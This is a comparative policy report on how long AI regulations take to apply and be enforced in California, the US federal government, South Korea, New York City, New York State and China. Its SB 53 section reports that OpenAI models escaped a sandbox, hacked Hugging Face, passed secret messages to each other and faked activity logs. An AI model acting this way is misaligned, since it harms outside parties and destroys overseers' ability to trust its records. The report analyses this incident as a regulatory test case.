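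California's rules cover businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about people. They give consumers the right to information about the technology and the right to opt out of its use. According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, the rules also let consumers appeal major AI-based decisions and require businesses to write a risk analysis before using personal information in new high-risk ways.

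The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed its rules considerably before finalizing them. It removed references to "artificial intelligence" and took behavioural advertising out of the automated-decision rules after comments from the public and Governor Gavin Newsom, according to Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations After Over a Year in Drafting* (2025). The 2024 proposal covered tools that "substantially facilitate" a human decision, meaning that their output is a key factor in it, but the final rules cover only tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. For example, the 2024 text could have applied to a recruiter who uses a program's ranking of applicants but properly reviews each application and has the authority to overrule the ranking, while the final text does not.

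It's hard to know how much the delay contributed to this narrowing. Each new draft gave businesses another opportunity to ask for changes, but even a quick rulemaking would have given them at least one. Jennifer Urban, who chairs the agency's board, defended the result as strong protection that is "responsive to the realities of business implementation".

Some related duties will come much later. According to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), the largest businesses have until 1 April 2028 to certify their first cybersecurity audits. Those with revenue below $50 million have until 1 April 2030, 3,436 days after the vote. Businesses had to comply with the risk assessment requirements from 1 January 2026, but they don't have to send the agency a summary until April 2028.

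### The reporting rule for large training runs

California's rules were very late but survived, unlike a federal rule on large AI models. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report on their work. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a proposed rule 317 days later, on 11 September 2024.

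*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a proposal in the Federal Register, covered owners of very large computing clusters and any US company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or planned to do so within six months. The threshold for training is ten times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. BIS thought that no more than 15 companies exceeded the proposal's thresholds at the time.

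Companies would have had to notify BIS every quarter. A developer planning a large training run for September would have had to declare it by 15 April. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The questions would have covered the training, who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) and how the company protected them. BIS would also have asked for the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and other flaws.

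The comment period closed on 11 October 2024. President Trump took office 101 days later, on 20 January 2025, and revoked the executive order the same day, leaving the rule unfinished. At the median pace in the Cato Institute's data, BIS would have published the final rule in mid-October 2025, about nine months after the revocation. Because the rule never imposed a duty on any company, its implementation delay can't be measured.

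Some companies still had to report under an interim measure that needed no new rule. On 26 January 2024, 88 days after the order, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about the industries that support national defence "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". According to Wilson Sonsini, major developers and computing providers had sent initial responses by the time BIS proposed the rule.

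The survey was quick because BIS used an existing power over named companies, but it was narrower than the planned rule. It did not cover developers that BIS had failed to identify, and it did not require the companies it covered to report again each quarter when their plans changed. The rule would have given everyone above the threshold an ongoing duty to report. A company that stopped such work would have had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

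The survey may therefore have given the government useful information about early 2024, but that information would soon have been out of date. Revoking the order did not repeal the Defense Production Act, so a later administration could send another survey without waiting for a rule.

### The AI diffusion rule

BIS moved faster with its export rule on advanced chips and models. It published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of president. The rule required a licence, with exceptions, to export certain advanced chips to any country, and added controls on the weights of some advanced closed models. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions.

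BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which avoided the long wait for a proposal and comments beforehand. It formally took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before publication, as GAO noted in a later legal decision. Exporters had until 15 May, 120 days after publication, to comply with most of it, and until 15 January 2026 for the rest. Comments were also due on 15 May, so most of the duties would have started before BIS could revise the rule in response.

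On 13 May, two days before that date, BIS told exporters in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the department was abandoning the rule. BIS argued that the requirements would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler instructed enforcement officials not to apply the rule.

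The press release announcing the end of the rule could not remove it from the export regulations. BIS said it would publish a regulation to formalise the rescission and issue a replacement later. Until BIS formalised the rescission, the text of the regulations stayed the same, as the law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out to its clients. BIS sent a final rule to OIRA on 26 February 2026 that apparently would have removed parts of the framework, but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). No replacement had appeared by 5 June 2026, when Holland & Knight (2026) described the state of the rules as uncertain.

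The main duties probably began to apply legally on 15 May 2025, after a lag of 120 days. In practice, nobody has had to comply with them, because the only body that could enforce them had promised not to. An exporter who ignores the rule relies on that promise, much as companies in Colorado would have to rely on the attorney general's offer to pursue only serious violations at first.

In November 2025, according to Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged this way of ending a regulation by asking GAO to decide whether the press release was a rule. If it was, the agency had to send it to Congress before it could take effect. GAO issued its decision on 12 May 2026, but the legal position remained unclear enough that Pillsbury saw companies making their own risk-based choices about compliance.

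### When a president's term ends first

The basic reason both federal rules failed is that the work, including the time companies had to prepare, lasted longer than the administration that wanted the rule. At the average pace of the 16 rules GAO studied, an agency that began on inauguration day would publish its final rule just after the president's 1,461-day term ended, with the compliance period still to come. Biden's order came with 448 days left in his term, about half the 2.4 years that an economically significant rule usually takes, according to Public Citizen.

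The risk depends on how far the rule has progressed. A new administration can abandon a proposal simply by stopping work on it. Trump's first administration withdrew or paused more than 1,500 rulemakings, according to Public Citizen's *Trump Has Stopped or Delayed More Than 1,500 Rulemakings*. That was far more than under President Obama at a similar point but roughly the same as under President George W. Bush, so the practice is older than the current dispute over AI.

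An agency can still withdraw a finished rule before it is published. The D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, described a visa rule that the Labor Department announced as final in the last days of Trump's first term. The department withdrew it under Biden while the Federal Register's office was still processing it, and issued a different version in 2022.

Publication gives a rule more protection, but it remains vulnerable in the months before companies must comply. GAO found in 2009 that after every change of party in the White House since 1981, the incoming administration had recommended that agencies delay the effective dates of rules issued late in the previous administration and reconsider them. Once a rule applies, repealing it normally requires another round of notice and comment. Companies have also spent money on compliance by then, so some may have less interest in a repeal.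 The diffusion rule came within two days of its compliance date. But an earlier date might not have saved it, since Kessler could have given the same instruction to enforcement officials a week after the duties began.

Agencies know about this limit and try to finish in time. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of rules from 1997 to 2014, found that agencies complete rules faster when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, before that party loses the power to direct them. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2018) reports that the Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations published about 2.5 times as many economically significant rules in their final transition periods as at other times.

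Public Citizen's *‘Midnight Rules’ Take Years to Cross the Finish Line* found that these late rules had taken 3.6 years on average, which suggests that many are slow projects being completed, although critics call them rushed. The criticism fits the diffusion rule better in one respect, because BIS took no comments on the text before issuing it.

A long lag does not always lead to reversal. California's lag lasted longer than a presidential term, but Newsom was governor throughout the rulemaking, and the agency's mandate came from a ballot measure that a new governor could not have revoked. The federal reporting rule depended on an executive order, which the next president could revoke without Congress. If Congress had required the reporting by statute, the new administration could still have delayed the rule, but it would have had a legal duty that companies or advocacy groups might have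 asked a court to enforce.

Federal agencies can also make changes that take effect immediately. On 15 January 2026, a year after the diffusion rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the policy on exporting certain chips to China and Macau. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse such licences, but would now judge each application separately. According to BIS, the change applied from the day of publication. Applicants had to meet conditions, including independent testing of the chips in the United States, but companies that didn't want to export had nothing to prepare, so an immediate start was much easier to justify than it would be for a new reporting duty. A later administration could restore the old presumption just as quickly.

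## South Korea and New York City: rules in force with little or no penalty

The US export-control agency told exporters that it would not enforce the diffusion rule because it planned to abolish the rule. South Korea and New York City kept their AI laws, but companies that broke them have faced little risk of a penalty. When South Korea's AI Basic Act began to apply in January 2026, the government promised to hold off on most fines and investigations for at least a year. The agency that enforces New York City's law on automated hiring tools has been able to issue fines since July 2023, but it has mostly waited for complaints and received only two in the first two years.

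| | South Korea | New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 21 January 2025 | 11 December 2021 |
| Date of application | 22 January 2026 | 1 January 2023 |
| Lag to duty (days) | 366 | 386 |
| Start of ordinary enforcement | 22 January 2027 at the earliest | 5 July 2023 |
| Days from adoption to ordinary enforcement | At least 731 | 571 |

South Korea's National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024. The table measures the delay from the Act's promulgation (official publication) in January 2025, the closest match to the starting point for EU acts.

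### South Korea kept its start date

The Act applies to companies that develop AI or offer services built on it. In *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Eichen divides the law's requirements into three groups. Companies must be open about their use of generative AI and "high-impact" AI, the Act's term for systems in sensitive areas such as healthcare and nuclear safety. Developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, have safety duties. High-impact systems also need human oversight and other internal controls.

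South Korea published its law about six months after the EU published the AI Act, but these duties all took effect at once, before most of the EU's did. They started on the planned date. The government had confirmed that date the day before, as summarised in MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026).

The detailed rules came much later than the Act. Eichen notes that the Act gives little detail on the scope of its obligations, so companies needed the government's enforcement decree to know which obligations applied to them. For example, a mid-sized foreign company could not tell from the Act alone whether it might need a representative in South Korea, because the decree sets the thresholds. According to the US International Trade Administration, a company can qualify through total annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million), AI revenue of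 at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million), or an average of a million daily users in the country.

*South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026) reported that the decree and its sub-rules took effect on the same day as the Act. The National Assembly was also still changing the Act itself, and approved revisions on 30 December 2025. BABL AI's *South Korea’s Revised AI Basic Act to Take Effect January 22* described the decree as "largely" finalised at that point. Companies therefore had at most 23 days with the final text, the same time that model providers in the EU had with the finished code of practice.

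The guidelines were not settled either. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, planned a task force from February 2026 to review both the Act and its guidelines. Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry* warned companies to expect changes. Start-ups complained on the first day that the language was vague, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026).

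When the EU had a similar problem with its high-risk rules, it postponed the duties, but South Korea let its duties start and postponed the penalties. South Korea's approach gave companies a reason to begin labelling AI content and assigning people to oversee high-impact systems, even if their first attempts fell short of what the ministry wanted.

### At least a year without fines

The grace period covers fines and "fact-finding investigations", in which the ministry checks whether a company complies. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) mentions only fines and gives the period as one year, but Yoo and the Korean law firm Shin & Kim both say it lasts at least one year and also covers investigations. The earliest it can end is therefore 22 January 2027, and the ministry may extend it.

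The grace period appears to rest on the ministry's announcement, not on a clause in the Act. The fines remain in the statute, and the ministry can still investigate and fine companies in exceptional cases. By the strict definition, the lag to enforceability is only 366 days, because the ministry had its powers from the first day, although it has chosen not to use them in most cases. In the EU, by contrast, the law withheld the Commission's powers over model providers for a year.

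The announcement protects companies less than a statutory delay would, as does the Colorado attorney general's promise to focus on serious violations at first. But regulators would find it awkward to punish a company for an ordinary mistake after telling everyone to treat the first year as a time to learn.

The suspended fines are also small, with a maximum of 30 million won (about $20,000), according to Park (2026). Acts that can lead to a fine include failing to appoint a domestic representative, disobeying a corrective order and refusing an inspection, according to Cooley. Fines of this size are negligible for a large AI company, so suspending them probably made little difference to its decisions.

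Suspending investigations matters more than suspending fines. Through investigations, the ministry could learn which companies had misunderstood the rules, and it could then order them to fix the problem without fining them. The announced grace period doesn't expressly cover corrective orders, but it is hard to issue one without first establishing what a company has done. As in the EU, late guidance is a better reason to postpone fines than to postpone investigations. Routine checks would also have shown the ministry which of its guidelines needed rewriting.

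The ministry set up a support desk for companies that ask for help, but a company that wants to avoid attention has no reason to call it.

The government kept to this approach during 2026. A further amendment took effect on 21 July, but Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) describes measures to promote AI, such as having public bodies consider AI products first, and to support people who have difficulty using it. In October, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례* (심, 2026), a report on the views of Amazon's cloud business, still described a first year focused on guidance over punishment and presented this as a possible model for other countries. Amazon sells AI services, so its approval is not strong evidence that light enforcement protects the public.

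### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer may use an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so at the top rate an employer would owe more than South Korea's maximum fine within two weeks.

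The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If the tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, women have an "impact ratio" of 0.7. As a rule of thumb, US regulators may look more closely for discrimination when the ratio is below 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 has complied with the law, though the figure might help a rejected applicant in a discrimination lawsuit.

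The City Council set 1 January 2023 as the law's start date and left the details to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. According to CIO Dive, the department published draft rules in September 2022, held a hearing in November and issued a revised draft in December. It held a second hearing in January and issued the final rules in April. The 4A's' *NYC Delays Enforcement of Its Law* reported that the department postponed enforcement to 15 April because it had received so many comments. The department later postponed it again to 5 July, 185 days after the original start date. The duty arguably still applied from January, because the date was in the Council's law and the department could postpone only its own enforcement.

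The final rules left employers a lot of discretion. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which under the rules means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. An employer that counts a program's ranking of applicants as 60% of its decision therefore needs an audit, while one that uses the same program but gives the ranking and an interview equal weight does not. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that each company essentially makes this assessment for itself.

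### What 155 students could find

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested how much of the required information a job seeker could find. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

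| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The sample was drawn at random from a list based mainly on employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or restaurants. The list also included employers already known from a pilot search to have published audits, which probably made the share with audits higher than in an ordinary sample of such employers.

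Despite these low numbers, the other employers may not have broken the law. Some may not use automated tools, or may give a tool's output too little weight for the law to apply. Others could have emailed their notice to applicants, which the students would not have seen because they did not apply for jobs. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law or has no duty to publish one.

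Some employers appear to have held back audits. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients that paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. One employer took down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York.

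It can be rational for an employer to hide a bad audit result. One violation fined at the top rate for a full year would cost $547,500, but a discrimination case can cost much more, and a published audit could be evidence in it. The employer has even more reason to hide the result if it doubts that the city will check.

The law did change some employers' behaviour without fines. One employer told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found that some employers were avoiding the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. Avoiding the tools may protect applicants from a biased program, but it doesn't show that the people who assess them instead judge more fairly.

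### An enforcer waiting for complaints

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the auditors interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and made test calls to 311, the city's public hotline. The auditors also repeated the department's review of 32 companies.

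The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools, according to Hoodline (2026). This was partly because complaints got lost. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

Better call handling would solve only part of the problem. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page invites people to report employers that used a tool without an audit or a notice. But applicants usually learn about the tool from the notice, so those who don't receive one have little reason to suspect that software was involved.

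The department found one problem in its review of the 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the quality of the audits and the independence of the auditors. Some companies may have had several, so fewer than 17 companies may have been involved. The department had taken the companies' names from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so its review could not identify companies that had published nothing.

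Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it. The Comptroller's reading seems more likely, because the department defended its approach by citing a lack of resources, not a lack of authority.

That defence has some merit. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head told the City Council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no extra resources for the law. She described an "education-first approach". Still, the department could have written clear complaint instructions cheaply, and it made little use of the technical experts in another city office.

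The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. This is a weak argument, because the department seldom looked for violations and most of its callers were sent elsewhere. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better complaint handling and closer reviews of bias audits. But it declined to take the steps most likely to reach employers that had published nothing: studying why complaints were so rare, setting up a process for finding violations without complaints, and fully investigating the potential violations that the auditors had found.

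This may change under Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official who took over the department in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes early cases about delivery workers' pay and illegal job-placement fees, but none about hiring software. By November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The department also had more staff and a new research and analytics division. A bill introduced in the City Council in 2026 would create an office that has its own complaint portal and recommends enforcement actions.

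### When enforcement becomes real

South Korea's gap comes from a grace period that ends in January 2027 at the earliest, a date companies can plan for even though the ministry may extend it. New York never announced a suspension, so its gap has no set end date. The 571-day lag to enforceability is correct for Local Law 144, but it greatly understates how long an employer could ignore the law with little risk. The Comptroller's findings add almost two years, up to June 2025, and the department's refusal to look for employers that disclosed nothing suggests that the gap lasted longer.

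South Korea could run into New York's problem once its grace period ends. According to Shin & Kim, companies can decide whether their AI is high-impact or ask the authorities to decide. In July 2026, Edaily reported that industry was still worried about the criteria for that decision. A company that wrongly decides its system is not high-impact may leave no public trace, much like a New York employer that decides it needs no audit. The ministry will have to find such companies through its own investigations, a power it has mostly not used so far.

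## State frontier-model laws and China's rules: the shorter delays

South Korea and New York City each gave companies about a year before their AI laws applied. California gave the developers of the most advanced models 94 days, and China once gave chatbot providers 33 days. New York State adopted a law much like California's, but its duties start more than a year after the governor first signed it.

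| Rule | Adoption | Date of application | Lag to duty (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI services | 13 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 33 |
| China, amended Cybersecurity Law | 28 October 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 65 |
| California, SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 94 |
| China, labelling of AI content | 14 March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | 171 |
| New York State, RAISE Act | 19 December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 378 |

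The lags for China's two administrative rules start at publication, while New York's starts at the first signature. New York's lag is 280 days if counted from the signature on the final text in March 2026.

### California's law on frontier models

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The act covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

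The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduces that risk and protects unreleased models from theft. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months by default.

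Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. They must not punish employees who work on these risks if those employees report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting.

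Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

SB 53 does not set a start date for these duties, so the date comes from the *California Constitution, Article IV, § 8*, under which most bills passed in a regular session take effect on a 1 January soon after enactment. The legislature would have had to write a later date into the bill to give companies more time. The bill does not postpone the penalties either, so the lag to enforceability is also 94 days.

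### Why SB 53 did not have to wait for standards

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate enough, so somebody has to decide how accurate that is. SB 53 avoids that question by having each developer set its own limits and holding it to them. For example, a company might decide that a model is dangerous if it can help a beginner make a biological weapon, and promise to test for that before every release. The duty applies whether or not the state agrees with the limit or the test.

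The major developers had already done most of the preparation. The legislature noted that they were publishing such frameworks voluntarily, so the law mainly made an existing practice mandatory. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

The legislature also removed a possible source of delay. An earlier version of the bill gave the attorney general power to write rules, but the final version replaced this with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The state mainly had to build a way to receive reports. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page now links to a portal for incident reports and risk summaries.

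California gave its own agencies more time than it gave companies. Cal OES and the attorney general do not have to start producing annual reports until 1 January 2027, a year after the companies' duties began. The California Department of Technology took public comments until the end of May 2026 and has until 1 January 2027 to recommend changes to the law's definitions, including the computing threshold.

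### The first year under SB 53

The first public accusation came 40 days after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". A weakness of letting companies write their own commitments is that they can benefit from unclear wording.

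The larger test came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a Cal OES official said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the law probably did not cover the incident. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They consider the last condition the hardest to meet, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

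KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the law's exclusion when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The exclusion covers tests meant to bring out deception, whereas OpenAI was measuring hacking ability. In late August, after the hearing, outside investigators added to the evidence of deception, reporting that the models had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Cal OES reached its conclusion before those findings came out, though the conclusion may still be right.

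The public cannot yet tell how many incidents companies have reported, because SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The first annual report should help, although it will contain only anonymous totals.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August. He served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state sued in mid-November, accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Scripps News' *California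 AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the case as being about public nuisance and deceptive safety claims. Public nuisance doctrine is much older than SB 53, so the lawsuit alone doesn't show that SB 53 gave the state a new power.

### New York's similar law and longer wait

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act shows how much procedure can add to a delay. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* (2025). The law firm wrote that she had signed a revised version, but according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), she signed the original bill on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the revision came later.

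This is an established practice in New York, known as a chapter amendment. The governor signs a bill, and the legislature then passes a second one with the agreed changes. Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The compromise used much of California's text but kept some of New York's own provisions. Hochul objected in a memorandum that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

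Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was signed by Governor* dates the second signature to 27 March 2026. Companies therefore had no final text for the first 98 days of the delay, though lawyers were already telling clients in December that the start date was 1 January 2027.

The remaining 280 days are harder to justify by what companies have to do. Like SB 53, the law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and report incidents, according to Davis Polk. A developer that already complies in California has done much of the work. The state has more to prepare. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office in the Department of Financial Services will have the power to write rules, and developers must file disclosures with the state. Setting up this office takes time, which is probably the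 best reason for the later date.

The new office may justify some of the delay. New York copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, so its law has the same gap that the Hugging Face case exposed. Arnold and Llerena argue that rulemaking power lets an agency refine such definitions as it learns more. California has to pass another statute to change its definition.

### China's 33 days

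China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services came out on 13 July 2023 and applied from 15 August. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, respect intellectual property, take steps against discrimination and prevent banned content, including content that incites subversion of the state.

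These duties are broader than California's, yet they took effect quickly, mainly because the CAC did not need a new law. The legislature had already passed laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and the measures rely on them for most penalties. The CAC already had the necessary powers and staff, and since March 2022 it had run a registry where companies file details of their recommendation algorithms. For chatbots that could influence public opinion, the 2023 measures required a filing in the same registry and a security assessment.

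The filing requirement also meant that the unfinished work of interpreting China's rules delayed companies' products more than it delayed the rules. A provider of a public chatbot generally cannot launch in China until the regulator is satisfied, whereas a company in the EU can sell a high-risk system while the rules for it are pending. Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the Chinese measures took effect.

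China's cybersecurity standards committee published detailed technical guidance in February 2024, more than six months after the measures took effect. It explained how to assess training data and test a model's answers, for instance with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Until then, companies depended heavily on what officials told them during the filing process. The CAC applied its measures without waiting for this detail, unlike the EU with its high-risk rules.

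### A label and its standard on the same day

The rules on labelling AI-generated content had a longer delay but were more detailed. The CAC and three other bodies published them on 14 March 2025, and they applied from 1 September. Services must add a label that people can see or hear, plus a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users when content is, or may be, AI-generated.

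A mandatory national standard took effect on the same day and explains how to do this. For example, the text of a visible label on an image must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shorter side in height. An engineer could build the feature from that instruction without waiting for legal interpretation. The EU's comparable duty to mark AI content had a lag of 751 days for new generators, more than four times as long. It relies on a voluntary code for the detail.

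The CAC released the first public draft on 14 September 2024, 352 days before the duty took effect. Companies could see roughly what was coming from then on, but they had the final wording for only the last 171 days.

China's legislature can also move quickly. It amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The new article on AI mostly commits the state to supporting research and strengthening ethics rules and risk monitoring, so AI companies had little to prepare.

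There is some evidence that companies complied with the earlier rules. The CAC counted 302 registered generative AI services by the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year. Large platforms such as WeChat and Douyin introduced labelling requirements for users when the 2025 rules took effect. But in June 2025, the CAC reported that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in a campaign against AI misuse, which also targeted unregistered services. Many providers were evidently still ignoring the rules nearly two years after the 2023 measures took effect. These figures come from the regulator itself, and they don't show how much unlabelled content remains online.

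### Conditions for a short lag

California and China already had authorities that could enforce their new rules. The EU's member states had to name theirs, and New York has to set up an office. Because New York's duties are so close to California's, its longer delay (378 days, compared with 94 in California) must come mostly from the extra round of legislation and the new office.

The quick rules also did not make companies wait for standards or guidance that had yet to be written. California left the detail to the companies, China issued its labelling rules together with a standard, and China's 2023 measures left much of the detail to officials. The labelling standard is the easiest of these approaches to copy without weakening the law, but it suits a narrow technical task, and a similar standard for treating job applicants fairly would have taken longer to write.

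A short delay is also much less of a burden when a company has to formalise something it already does. California's large developers already had safety frameworks, and China had required labels on some synthetic content since January 2023.

### What the speed cost

California gave up stronger requirements to move quickly. In September 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. SB 53 requires neither. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. The 94 days also exclude the year between that veto and Newsom's signature on SB 53.

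Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks, so it depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reported that late amendments left fewer people covered by the law's whistleblower rules. The rules protect only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

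Defenders see the light duties as a sensible start. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. That is a good reason to pass a simple law first, but only if the law collects the evidence. SB 53 did not require a report on the best-known AI incident of its first year, and the public learned the details because OpenAI chose to disclose them.

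California has started to fill the gaps, but the stronger measures will take longer. In August, OpenAI asked the state to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists a new state law on voluntary audits, whose criteria for approving auditors are due in May 2027, and another that creates a register of AI auditors from 2029. Creating a profession of qualified auditors takes longer than the 94 days in which a state can require a company to publish a document. In September, Newsom also ordered agencies to recommend options for mandatory checks and wider incident reporting.

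In China, the main drawback is official discretion. The 2023 measures set no passing standard for a service's security assessment and no deadline for the authorities to finish it, so a company whose filing stalls has little basis for challenging the delay. The authorities also use the same process to check for safety and to enforce political censorship.

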